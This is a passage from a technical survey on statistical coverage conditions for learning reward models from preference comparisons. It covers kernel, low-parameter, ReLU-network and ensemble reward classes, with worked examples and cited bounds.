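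The estimator of the function at a point averages the observed values within distance $h$. For an $L$-Lipschitz function, its mean squared error under the target distribution is at most of order $L^2h^2 + \rho_h/n$, with the noise level and the function's size held fixed. A larger $h$ includes more data, but the added data are less relevant because they are farther from the point.

For the target at $t = 0.5$, the ball has probability $2h$, and the best radius gives a mean squared error of order $n^{-2/3}$. For target B, the ball contains no data until $h$ exceeds 1/2, so the first term cannot fall below $L^2/4$, which matches the error that the Lipschitz class leaves there. Pathak and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for families of distributions on an interval, defined by how fast $\rho_h$ grows as $h$ shrinks.

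Nearby data helps less as the number of dimensions grows. If responses are spread over a $k$-dimensional cube and the target and data distributions are the same, the root-mean-square error falls as $n^{-1/(2+k)}$. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data for $k = 1$ and 4,096 times as much for $k = 10$. A Lipschitz assumption on a language model's high-dimensional features therefore provides little practical coverage unless the responses lie close to a much smaller set.

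*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) measures how much of the target distribution lies where data are sparse. It uses the average of $p^{-\gamma}$ under the target, where $p$ is the density of the data. For Lipschitz functions on a line, a finite average at $\gamma = 2/3$ is enough for the usual rate of $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. If the average is finite only for smaller $\gamma$, the rate slows to about $n^{-\gamma}$. For a uniform target, a finite chi-square divergence is a stronger condition, since it requires a finite average at $\gamma = 1$. The theory also covers data with unbounded support, for which $\rho_h$ can be infinite.

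The analyses of observed values by Ma, Pathak and Zamolodtchikov control the squared error over the target's responses, but policy selection needs only the average error. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023) study this average directly in *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap*. For kernel classes, they give an estimator whose error matches a lower bound up to a constant factor, where part of the bound is a modulus of continuity. In one simulation, the density ratio grows as $(1-x)^{-a}$ near the edge of the data. The predicted mean squared error is of order $1/n$ when $a$ is below 1, and of order $n^{-3/(a+2)}$ when $a$ is above 1 and the ratio's second moment is infinite. For $a = 2$, the predicted exponent of $n$ was $-0.75$ and the measured exponent was $-0.76$.

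### Results for comparisons and for observed rewards

The analyses by Ma, Pathak, Zamolodtchikov, Mou, Pfister, Shen and their co-authors all assume that the learner observes a noisy reward for each response. Their negative results extend to comparisons more readily than their positive ones. Adding independent Gumbel noise to two rewards and reporting which sum is larger produces a comparison that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A learner that observes rewards with Gumbel noise could therefore generate the comparisons itself, so comparisons cannot reveal more than such rewards do. An upper bound for observed rewards needs a new proof before it applies to comparisons.

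The results on analytic functions are easier to apply to comparisons. They concern the functions themselves and assume a bound on the data error, so the source of the error does not matter. For comparisons, FREEHAND's guarantee bounds the root-mean-square error, the version Grabovsky and Hovsepyan use.

However, FREEHAND's theorem is weak for rough classes as it stands. It measures the size of a class by the number of brackets of width $1/n$ needed to cover it. For Lipschitz rewards on an interval, the logarithm of this number grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound on $\varepsilon_n^2$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Wider brackets, with a correspondingly larger slack, would give $\varepsilon_n^2$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is still slower than the $n^{-2/3}$ rate achievable with observed rewards.

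Direct work on kernels and comparisons has concentrated on learners that choose what to compare next. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) assumes, like several papers from 2024 and 2025, that the reward belongs to a known kernel space. It fits the reward by regularized logistic regression with a *dueling kernel*, which measures the similarity of two pairs:

$$k_2\big((y,y'),(z,z')\big) = k(y,z)-k(y,z')-k(y',z)+k(y',z').$$

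The paper also derives a confidence width for each pair. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel regression, in a sequential setting. Guarantees for sequential learners do not transfer directly to a fixed dataset, because a sequential learner can choose to compare responses with uncertain estimates.

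The dueling kernel is nonetheless useful offline, because it makes the regularized coefficient computable without listing any features. Let $K$ be the matrix of dueling-kernel values between the $n$ recorded pairs, and let $g$ contain the average dueling-kernel value between each recorded pair and a pair made up of one response from the target and one from the baseline. Then, with the covariance estimated from the recorded pairs,

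$$C_\lambda^2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - g^\top(K+2n\lambda I)^{-1}g\Big).$$

The term $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ is also an average of kernel values. As with linear rewards, the calculation requires no labels. The result is reliable only if the kernel and norm bound are well chosen.

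## Nonlinear rewards with few parameters

The kernel classes in the previous section have infinitely many features, but the designer fixes them in advance. Other reward classes have only a few unknown parameters, which enter the reward nonlinearly. For example, a designer might believe that quality grows exponentially with some score at an unknown rate. Near the true reward, such a class is approximately linear, with features that depend on the true parameters. Further away, two parameter vectors can give the same predictions on all the data but different values for the target policy.

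### Gradients as features

Let $r_\theta$ be the reward with parameter vector $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the true vector. For $\theta$ close to $\theta^*$, a first-order expansion of the error gives

$$e_\theta(y) = r_{\theta^*}(y) - r_\theta(y) \approx -(\theta-\theta^*)^\top g(y), \qquad g(y) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big|_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

This is the error of a linear reward whose features are the entries of $g$, which measure how sensitive the reward is to each parameter. Near the truth, the coverage coefficient is therefore the Mahalanobis formula for linear rewards with $g$ in place of $\phi$:

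$$C_{\text{loc}}^2 = \tfrac12\,\Delta_g^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}\Delta_g,$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the difference between the mean gradients under the target and the data, and $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of the gradients over the data. The formula assumes that $\Sigma_g$ is invertible and that $\theta^*$ is not at the edge of the parameter range. The terms it omits are of order $\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$, so their relative effect vanishes as $\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$.

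This *local coefficient* does not depend on how the reward class is parameterized, because a smooth change of coordinates only recombines the entries of $g$. However, the gradient varies with $\theta$ unless the class is linear, so the coefficient depends on $\theta^*$, which the learner does not know.

### The reward exp(θt)

On the line, the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and target B always produces $t = 1.5$. Let the reward be $r_\theta(t) = e^{\theta t}$, whose gradient in $\theta$ is $t e^{\theta t}$.

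If the true $\theta$ is 0, the gradient is $t$, and the local coefficient is the linear one, $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. If the true $\theta$ is 1, the gradient $te^t$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.597 over the data, and equals 6.72 at target B, so the local coefficient is $5.72/\sqrt{2\times0.597} \approx 5.24$. At $\theta = 2$ it is 9.79. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient. Other factors being equal, a dataset with the same distribution therefore has to be about 4.6 times as large if $\theta$ is 1 rather than 0, and 16 times as large if it is 2.

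The full coefficient also depends on candidates far from the truth. The table lists some of these candidates for a true $\theta$ of 1 and a class with values from 0 to 2. The coefficient's denominator is the error on the data.

| Candidate $\theta$ | Error on the data | Undervaluation of target B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.76 | 3.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.94 | 4.50 |
| just below 1 | near 0 | near 0 | 5.24 |
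| 1.5 | 0.70 | −4.40 | −6.27 |
| 2 | 1.84 | −14.13 | −7.68 |

Candidates below 1 undervalue target B, and their ratios rise towards 5.24 as the candidates approach the true value of 1. Candidates above 1 overvalue target B, and their error on it is larger for the same error on the data because the exponential curves upwards. The one-sided coefficient of Zhan and colleagues counts only undervaluation, so it is 5.24. A coefficient that counted errors of both signs would be 7.68.

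Only the smaller figure matters for a pessimistic learner, since adding larger values of $\theta$ to the confidence set does not change target B's worst-case score. A learner that acts on its best fit can be harmed by overestimating $\theta$. Suppose target B's true advantage over the baseline is 2.76 and another response's advantage is known to be 4. With a fitted $\theta$ of 1.5, the best-fit learner would estimate target B's advantage as 7.17, choose target B and lose 1.24 relative to the other response. The pessimistic learner would choose the other response as long as the true $\theta$ was in its confidence set.

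A designer can rely on the one-sided coefficient of 5.24 only if they know that $\theta$ is 1. Allowing for any true value between 0 and 2 raises the coefficient to 9.79. If the true value is 0, every other candidate in the class overvalues target B, so the one-sided coefficient is zero, whereas the local formula gives 2.45.

### Rewards far from the truth

In the exponential example, the most harmful candidates are the ones closest to the truth. In other classes they can be far away. Consider

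$$r_\theta(t) = \theta^2 t + \theta\,t(t-1)$$

with a true $\theta$ of 1, and suppose the data contain only the responses $t=0$ and $t=1$, equally often. The gradient at the truth is $t^2+t$, which takes the values 0 and 2 on the data and 3.75 at target B, so the local coefficient is 1.94. But the rewards of the two recorded responses are 0 and $\theta^2$, so $\theta=-1$ fits every comparison exactly as well as the truth. It gives target B a reward of 0.75 instead of 2.25. The full coefficient is therefore infinite.

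If 1% of the recorded responses have $t = 0.5$, the local coefficient hardly changes, at 1.96, but the full coefficient becomes finite and is at least 21. Among 1,000 comparisons, about 20 pair a $t=0.5$ response with one of the others. Against $t=0$, the $t=0.5$ response should win 56% of the time if $\theta=1$ and 68% if $\theta=-1$, and 20 comparisons are too few to distinguish these rates reliably. With 10,000 comparisons, there are about 200 such pairs, which is usually enough to rule out $\theta=-1$.

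The same two phases occur whenever every distant parameter vector has an error above some minimum on the data. While the dataset is too small to detect that minimum error, distant candidates stay in the confidence set and the full coefficient matters. Once the dataset is large enough, only candidates near the truth remain, and the local coefficient determines the loss up to a second-order term. A gradient-based guarantee therefore also needs an assumption that excludes distant candidates.

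### Results for observed rewards

Zhang and colleagues estimate the value of a given policy from observed rewards, using functions $f_\theta$ that predict total future reward from a state and an action. The main term in their error bound contains the restricted chi-square divergence, which they compute over the span of the gradients at the true parameters. For a preference learner, the squared local coefficient $C_{\text{loc}}^2$ is half this divergence when the span also includes the constants.

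Their smoothness conditions are mild for a model with an explicit formula. The parameters and features must lie in closed, bounded sets, and the functions must have three continuous derivatives. They also assume a form of the earlier Bellman completeness condition, which is restrictive for long trajectories but has no counterpart when the learner scores complete responses. The gradient covariance must be nonsingular at the true parameters, and $g^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}g$ must be bounded over all states and actions, but density ratios can still be unbounded.

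Zhang and colleagues exclude distant parameters by assuming that the equations defining the estimator have only one solution when data are unlimited. Their finite-sample bound applies once the number of trajectories exceeds $B(\delta)^2$, where $B(\delta)$ is a constant that they prove exists but do not calculate. Yin, Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differentiable Function Approximation is Provably Efficient* that this constant could grow exponentially with trajectory length, which would make the bound useless in practice.

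Yin and colleagues replace it with explicit constants and study how to choose a policy rather than evaluate one. Their algorithm fits the parameters by least squares and subtracts a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$ at each state and action, where $g$ is computed at the fitted parameters and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the dataset plus a small regularization term. Because the penalty is applied to each state and action separately, it can overstate the uncertainty about a policy's average reward. The main term in the loss depends on the number of parameters, not the number of features that describe a state and action.

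Unlike in the linear case, the penalty is meaningful only if the fit is already close to the truth. Yin and colleagues ensure this with two conditions, which must hold for some constant $\nu > 0$ and all parameter vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f_{\theta_1}-f_{\theta_2})^2\big] \ge \nu\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\nabla f_\theta\,\nabla f_\theta^\top\big] \succ \nu I.$$

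The first condition excludes distant parameters that match on the data. The second requires the gradients to vary in every direction, even those that do not matter for the target policy. For linear functions, the two conditions are the same.

Yin and colleagues show that generalized linear models, which apply a known monotone function to a weighted sum of features, can satisfy both. The function's slope must stay bounded away from zero, and the features must vary in every direction. The reward $e^{\theta t}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 2 is an example, and any $\nu$ below 1/3 works for it on the line.

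In less regular classes, $\nu$ can be so small that the guarantee has no practical value. In the example with 1% of the data at $t=0.5$, $\nu$ is about 0.0006. The required sample size grows as $1/\nu^2$. If the learner observed rewards in this example, the theorem would apply only beyond 200 billion samples.

The conditions also need to be checked separately for comparison data. For example, the reward $\log(\theta t)$ is a monotone function of $\theta t$, so observed rewards determine $\theta$. But changing $\theta$ adds the same amount to every response's reward, so $\theta$ cannot be estimated from comparisons. This is harmless here because $\theta$ does not affect which policy is best.

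### Results for comparisons

With comparisons, the difficulty appears in the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood. Let $\eta_i = r_\theta(y_i^1)-r_\theta(y_i^0)$ be the reward difference in the $i$-th pair, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the labeller prefers $y_i^1$ and 0 otherwise. The second derivative is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\eta_i)\,\nabla\eta_i\nabla\eta_i^\top \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(o_i-\sigma(\eta_i)\big)\nabla^2\eta_i .$$

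The first sum is the information the data provide about the gradient features. The second sum is zero for linear rewards but can cancel part of the first for nonlinear ones.

Zhu and colleagues treat nonlinear rewards in an appendix, assuming bounds on the reward, its gradient and its second derivatives. They bound the second sum by a constant, so their bound on the parameter error does not go to zero as the data grow. They leave open whether this bound can be improved.

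*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) obtains a bound that does go to zero. At the true parameters, each factor $o_i-\sigma(\eta_i)$ is labelling noise with mean zero, so the second sum shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ there and grows at most in proportion to the distance from the true parameters. The paper's argument requires the second derivatives to change at a bounded rate, which is plausible for a smooth formula with bounded inputs and parameters.

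It leads to a quadratic inequality for the parameter error $x$, measured by its effect on the compared pairs:

$$a_2x^2 - a_1x + a_0 \ge 0.$$

Here $a_0$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, $a_1$ tends to a positive constant, and $a_2$ reflects the curvature of the reward. The inequality allows either a small error, close to $a_0/a_1$, or a large one, beyond about $a_1/a_2$. Chen and colleagues rule out the large error by assuming that all parameters lie in a ball around zero whose radius is below a threshold.

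This radius condition is the least plausible of their assumptions. For the reward $e^{\theta t}$ with a true $\theta$ of 1 and responses $t$ between 0 and 1.5, their constants require a radius below 0.001, even with unlimited data. But the ball needs a radius of at least 1 to contain the true $\theta$. Centring the ball on a prior guess would help only if the guess were already within 0.001 of the true $\theta$. The limitation comes from the proof, because comparisons between $t=0$ and $t=1$ are enough to determine $\theta$ in this example.

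The theorem also requires $\alpha$, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of gradient differences at the true parameters, to be positive. This is reasonable for a model with a few parameters that each have a distinct effect on the compared responses. Chen and colleagues argue that this condition is essential, and give a linear example in which the best of four responses never appears in the data. A pessimistic learner then never chooses that response and can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. But the learner can still match the best of the other three responses, which the data cover. A positive $\alpha$ is therefore necessary for learning every parameter, but not for matching a target policy that the data cover.

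Their bound on the policy's loss is for a learner without pessimism, so it must cover errors on any response. It multiplies the parameter error $x$ by twice the largest gradient norm divided by $\sqrt\alpha$. In the exponential example with a true $\theta$ of 1, this factor is at least 12.3, while the local coefficient for target B is 5.24.

### Using gradient coverage in practice

Chen and colleagues object that Zhan and colleagues' coefficient is hard to compute because it contains a supremum and the unknown true reward. They prove a second version of their own bound with $\alpha$ evaluated at the fitted parameters. The local coefficient can also be evaluated at the fitted parameters, and it has the advantage of depending on the target policy. Both calculations can be misleading if the fitted parameters are far from the true ones.

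They also propose fitting the reward only among parameters for which $\alpha$ exceeds a chosen level. This can stabilize the fit when data are scarce, but it may exclude the true parameters, because it removes any parameters about which the data would be uninformative.

Using $\alpha$ to decide what to compare next avoids this risk. In a simulated running task with an 84-parameter reward model, Chen and colleagues began with 100 comparisons, which gave 73% accuracy on a set of 10,000. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised the accuracy to 77%. When they instead chose the 50 samples to increase $\alpha$ and kept the constraint on $\alpha$ during fitting, accuracy reached 96%.

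When the reward has only one or two parameters, a designer can also compute the full coefficient before collecting any labels by searching a grid of possible true values and candidates. This search would find the candidate $\theta=-1$ in the example above, which cannot be found by calculations at $\theta=1$. Grid search quickly becomes infeasible as parameters are added, and in over-parameterized neural networks the gradient covariance is also usually singular.

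## Neural-network reward models

Most reward models for language models are neural networks with far more parameters than there are recorded comparisons. Bounds based on gradient features, such as that of Chen and colleagues, rarely apply to these networks because they need a positive smallest eigenvalue. The reward class is also less clear. It could be every function the network can represent, only those that differ in the last layer, or those that training tends to produce. The same data can cover a target policy well under one choice and not at all under another.

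### A unit that switches on beyond the data

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. On the line, where the data are uniform between 0 and 1, the unit $\max(t-1, 0)$ is zero on every recorded response, but it equals 0.5 at target B, which always produces $t = 1.5$.

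Suppose the network has at least one more unit than the true reward needs. Subtracting $s$ times this unit from the true reward gives a candidate that fits every comparison as well as the true reward does, but its value for target B is too low by $s/2$. The coverage coefficient is therefore infinite. If limits on the network's weights cap $s$ at $S$, the error on target B is bounded but never falls below $S/2$, as with Lipschitz rewards.

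Smooth activation functions help little. The smooth function $\tfrac1k\log(1+e^{k(t-1)})$ approaches that unit as $k$ grows. It is slightly above zero on the data, so the coefficient is finite for a fixed $k$. But this error alone gives a $C^2$ of 520 at $k=10$ and 425,000 at $k=100$, compared with 6 for linear rewards.

The same class causes no problem for target A, which is uniform on the upper half of the data. The worst single-ReLU error gives a $C^2$ of about 0.39, and adding units cannot raise $C^2$ above the unrestricted value of 0.5.

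### Eluder dimension and exponential lower bounds

In higher dimensions, a single unit can be zero on almost all responses without being outside the range of the data. Research on learners that choose their own data measures this with the *eluder dimension*. In the version used by Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, it is essentially the length $m$ of the longest sequence of responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ in the class such that, for every $i$,

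$$|f_i(y_i)-f^*(y_i)|>\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(y_j)-f^*(y_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

Here $f^*$ is the true function. For each response in the sequence, some function nearly matches $f^*$ on all earlier responses but is wrong about that one.

For linear functions of $d$ features with weights of length at most $R$, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$. For a single ReLU with a bias, Li and colleagues prove that it is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. With $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=10$, this lower bound is about 9.8 million.

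The proof uses $m$ vectors of length 1, no two of which have an inner product above $1-\varepsilon$. For each vector $u$, the unit $\max(\langle u,y\rangle-(1-\varepsilon),\,0)$ equals $\varepsilon$ at $u$ and zero at all the others. The largest possible $m$ grows exponentially with $d$.

The same construction gives the coverage coefficient for preference data. Let the data and the baseline be uniform over the $m$ vectors, and let the target policy always give the response $u$. If the true reward is the unit for $u$, a candidate that is zero everywhere is wrong only about $u$. The coefficient is then

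$$C^2=\frac{(1-1/m)^2}{2\,(1/m)(1-1/m)}=\frac{m-1}{2},$$

which is exactly half the chi-square divergence, the value for an unrestricted class. Even a class of single ReLUs can therefore require response-space coverage.

Learning can remain exponentially hard even if the learner chooses every response and observes its exact reward. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ trials for a one-layer ReLU reward in $d$ dimensions. In their example, the reward is $\max(\langle\theta,y\rangle-0.9,\,0)$ for an unknown vector $\theta$ of length 1. In 20 dimensions, only about one in 72 million uniformly drawn vectors of length 1 has a nonzero reward. A million comparisons of such vectors have less than a 3% chance of including a vector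 with nonzero reward, and in all other comparisons either vector is equally likely to be preferred. For the policy that always answers $\theta$, the squared coefficient is at least about 36 million.

Like the earlier negative results for observed rewards, this lower bound also holds when the learner sees only comparisons. However, it assumes that the learner starts without knowing where the good responses are. A dataset drawn from a policy that already produces good responses some of the time avoids this difficulty. The result is therefore an argument for response-space coverage and does not rule out learning from preferences.

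The example depends on the flat region. Dong and colleagues note that replacing the ReLU with a strictly increasing function with bounded derivatives makes the number of trials polynomial in the dimension. They also show that an algorithm that always tries the response with the highest plausible reward can need exponentially many trials even when the true reward is linear, if the learner's class includes two-layer networks.

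The eluder dimension appears in upper bounds that may be loose, so a large value does not prove that a problem is hard. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how a large value affects a standard bound on the total loss over $T$ rounds, which is of order $\sqrt{d_E T}$ for eluder dimension $d_E$. For ReLU networks, $d_E$ at the relevant accuracy is at least of order $T^{d-1}$, so the bound exceeds the trivial one. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) nevertheless gives an algorithm for one-layer ReLU rewards with a total loss of order $\sqrt T$. That rate cannot hold uniformly over the hard examples above, so it must rely on further conditions or on constants that can be very large.

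### Learning rates where the data are dense

Where the data do contain the target's responses, networks have a real advantage: they can learn efficiently from inputs with many coordinates if the inputs vary in only a few ways. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, study convolutional networks whose inputs have $D$ coordinates but lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$. They estimate the value of a fixed policy from observed rewards over $H$ steps. With $K$ samples per step, the error is at most of order

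$$\kappa_\chi\,H^2\,K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},\qquad \kappa_\chi=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(d_h,\mu_h)},$$

up to logarithms and constants. Here $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the functions to be learned, and $d_h$ and $\mu_h$ are the distributions of state-action pairs under the target and the data. The restricted chi-square divergence is taken over sums of a network and a smooth function.

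The exponent contains $d$ rather than $D$. With $\alpha=2$ and $d=4$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If the exponent contained $D=18{,}000$ instead, that multiple would be a number with about 2,700 digits.

Ji and colleagues use a simulated cart that balances a pole to test the theory's prediction that image resolution has little effect on the estimates. Four numbers describe the cart's state, but the network receives images with either 18,000 or 4,500 values. The data policy mixes 80% target policy with 20% random actions. With 5,000 samples, the target policy's estimated value is 60.4 from the larger images and 60.0 from the smaller ones. With 20,000 samples, the estimates are 65.0 and 65.1, close to the true value of 65.2. These results match the prediction, but the target policy differs only mildly from the data policy in this test.

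As in the earlier example on the line, the divergence can be small even when the density ratio is unbounded. For two normal distributions with identity covariance, the full chi-square divergence is $e-1\approx1.7$ when the means are a distance of 1 apart and about 8,100 when they are 3 apart.

However, restricting the divergence to this class does not reduce it further. Multiplying a function by a constant leaves the ratio in the definition unchanged, and smooth functions can approximate any function with finite variance over the data, so the supremum over smooth functions equals the full chi-square divergence. The low dimension of the surface makes the error on the data fall faster, but the coefficient is still infinite for a target policy whose responses are missing from the data.

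Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee for learning from comparisons. They fit a deep ReLU network by maximum likelihood, then choose the response with the highest fitted reward for each prompt from a finite list shared by all prompts. The true reward need not be a network, because the bound includes the error of approximating a smooth function with a network.

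The coverage condition uses the graph of compared responses from the discussion of unrestricted rewards. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix must exceed some $\kappa_\Lambda>0$, and the bound on the squared reward error is proportional to $1/\kappa_\Lambda$. With ten responses and all pairs equally common, this eigenvalue is 0.22. If one response appears in only 1% of comparisons, the eigenvalue is at most 0.011, so the bound is at least 20 times larger. The condition is a form of all-policy coverage, which is unrealistic for open-ended text.

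The rate also depends on how clear the preferences are. Luo and colleagues assume that the share of prompts for which the best response beats a rival with probability within $t$ of one half is at most of order $t^{a/(1-a)}$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1. For rewards with smoothness $\beta$ and inputs with $d$ coordinates, the loss is then of order

$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2a)}}$$

in the number of comparisons $N$, ignoring logarithms. Take $d=10$ and $\beta=2$. Halving this bound takes about 2.1 million times as many comparisons without the assumption, 16,384 times as many at $a=1/2$, and 128 times as many as $a$ approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a moderate error in the reward then rarely changes which response comes out best.

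In simulations with two responses, ten-dimensional prompts and 16,384 training comparisons, the loss falls and then rises as the networks grow, and a broad range of sizes comes close to the lowest loss. Making between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous raises the loss. The test prompts come from the training distribution, so neither the theorem nor the simulations apply to prompts from a different distribution.

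### Freezing all but the last layer

If a designer freezes a trained network and refits only its last layer, the reward is linear in the outputs of the layer below. The earlier formula for linear rewards then gives the coefficient, again without labels.

On the line, freezing the features makes a large difference for target B.

| Reward class | $C^2$ for target B |
|---|---|
| $t$ only | 6 |
| $t$ and $\max(t-0.5,0)$ | 19.5 |
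| $t$ and $\max(t-0.9,0)$ | 668 |
| $t$ and a ReLU that can switch on anywhere | infinite |

Fewer comparisons determine a unit's weight as its switching point gets closer to the edge of the data, and none determine it when training can move the switching point past the edge.

The coefficient also gives an approximate error bar. A Bayesian last layer starts from a normal prior on the last-layer weights and uses the curvature of the log-likelihood to approximate their distribution after training. If win rates are near one half and the data outweigh the prior, the variance of the target's estimated advantage over the baseline is about

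$$\frac{4C^2}{n}.$$

With $C^2=25$ and 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.1. In a feature direction without data, the variance stays at its prior value, so the method detects the missing coverage as long as the prior is wide.

Software often reports uncertainty for each response separately, which discards the correlation between their errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimation methods, gives each reward an interval and bounds a preference probability by subtracting the bottom of one interval from the top of the other. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, but subtracting the intervals this way treats it as 2. Averaging separate penalties over a policy's responses has a similar effect, as with the pointwise measure of coverage described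 earlier. The coefficient avoids both problems because it averages the features first.

A small coefficient indicates a small error only if the true reward is linear in the frozen features. In the earlier example, the reward rises with slope 1 until $t=1$ and then falls with slope $-1$. A linear fit predicts 1.5 for target B, whose true reward is 0.5. With 16,000 comparisons, the standard deviation from the formula above is about 0.04, but the actual error is 1. A network can fail in the same way if its last layer gives a harmful answer nearly the same features as a harmless one.

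*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under a feature-coverage condition, the learned policy's loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The paper cautions that ignoring misspecification in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### Disagreement among several reward models

Another common estimate comes from training several reward models with different random seeds and sometimes on different resamples of the data. A large spread in their scores for a response suggests that the data determine its reward poorly. To save computation, designers often share one pretrained network across the ensemble and train only a small head for each member.

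Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the usual ways of combining the scores are related. If the training objective penalizes Kullback-Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, they replace the reward of each response by

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\beta}\right),$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the scores of the $K$ members. This tends to the mean score for large $\beta$ and to the lowest score for small $\beta$. When the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, it approximates $m-v/(2\beta)$, which is the mean with a penalty on the variance.

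For other distributions, the variance penalty can give a value far from the exact one. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 1 and two give it $-1$. At $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance penalty gives 0.24. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact formula gives $-0.84$, but the variance penalty gives $-2.96$, far below every member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for five members. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would require 201 members.

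These rules are pessimistic about each response separately. FREEHAND instead uses one unfavourable reward function for the whole policy. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives the policy a value of 0, but its average score under either model is 0.5. An ensemble can follow FREEHAND more closely by computing each member's average advantage over the baseline and taking the lowest.

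Ensemble members can also agree in directions that the data do not cover. Suppose the members are linear heads on shared frozen features, all starting from zero weights. Gradient descent on comparisons changes the weights only in directions spanned by the recorded feature differences. All members therefore keep a weight of zero in every direction orthogonal to that span, even if each is trained on a different resample of the data. They agree perfectly in those directions, although the coverage coefficient there is infinite.

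Different random starting weights preserve some disagreement between heads in those directions, and *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps each head near its starting point. For linear heads, the amount of disagreement in those directions then depends on how widely the designer spread the starting weights, and it may not match how wrong the reward could be.

Full networks trained with separate seeds also differ in their features, but they still share an architecture, a dataset and often a pretrained model. In the example of a reward that rises until $t=1$ and then falls, every member might extend the rising part in the same way. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) as finding that reward ensembles can share failure modes, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

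*RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Bayesian last layers on both accuracy and calibration. It measures how often a model is confidently right, meaning the intervals of the two responses do not overlap and the preferred response scores higher, and how often it is confidently wrong. Model size and initialization mattered most for performance, and the paper suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with networks already tuned for reward modelling. This fits the analysis of frozen features, since better starting features make it more plausible that the true reward is nearly linear in them.

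### Does training choose harmless functions?

One objection to the negative results is that they concern the worst function in the class, whereas training returns a particular one. The line example supports this. A ReLU that is zero on every recorded response receives no gradient, so training on comparisons never changes it and would not push the weight on $\max(t-1,0)$ to a large negative value. Beyond the data, the fitted reward is linear except for bends from units initialized to switch on there.

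Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, discuss a more general result by Pedro Domingos, which relates networks trained by gradient descent to kernel methods. For a network with parameters $\theta$, define the *tangent kernel* $K_\theta(y,y')=\langle\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y),\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y')\rangle$. Applying the same chain-rule argument to comparisons gives the change in the reward of any response $y$ during training:

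$$\frac{d\,r_\theta(y)}{ds}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(o_i-\sigma(\eta_i)\big)\big(K_\theta(y,y_i^1)-K_\theta(y,y_i^0)\big).$$

Here $s$ is training time, and $\eta_i$ and $o_i$ are again the fitted reward difference and the label of the $i$-th pair. Training changes the reward of a new response only through the kernel, which measures that response's similarity to recorded responses. If the kernel is nearly constant during training, the designer can use it to compute the regularized coefficient for kernel classes, again without labels. In general the kernel changes with the parameters, so the features depend on the labels and the fitted network is not an ordinary kernel method.

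The reply is about the function that training returns, but the guarantees depend on the true reward function. Labellers' preferences may follow a reward that falls steeply beyond $t=1$, even if gradient descent never produces one. Excluding that function from the class makes the coefficient smaller, but it replaces the missing data with a stronger realizability assumption. The argument therefore holds only if the functions that training tends to return resemble human preferences outside the data, which is an empirical question.

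Courtois and colleagues find that networks can solve small, low-dimensional problems perfectly, and that the tangent kernel helps to explain their predictions. On a harder task, which involves the connectivity of shapes in the plane, the networks fail on examples too different from the training set. Training favoured the correct functions when the task was simple enough, but nothing in the training procedure ensured this.

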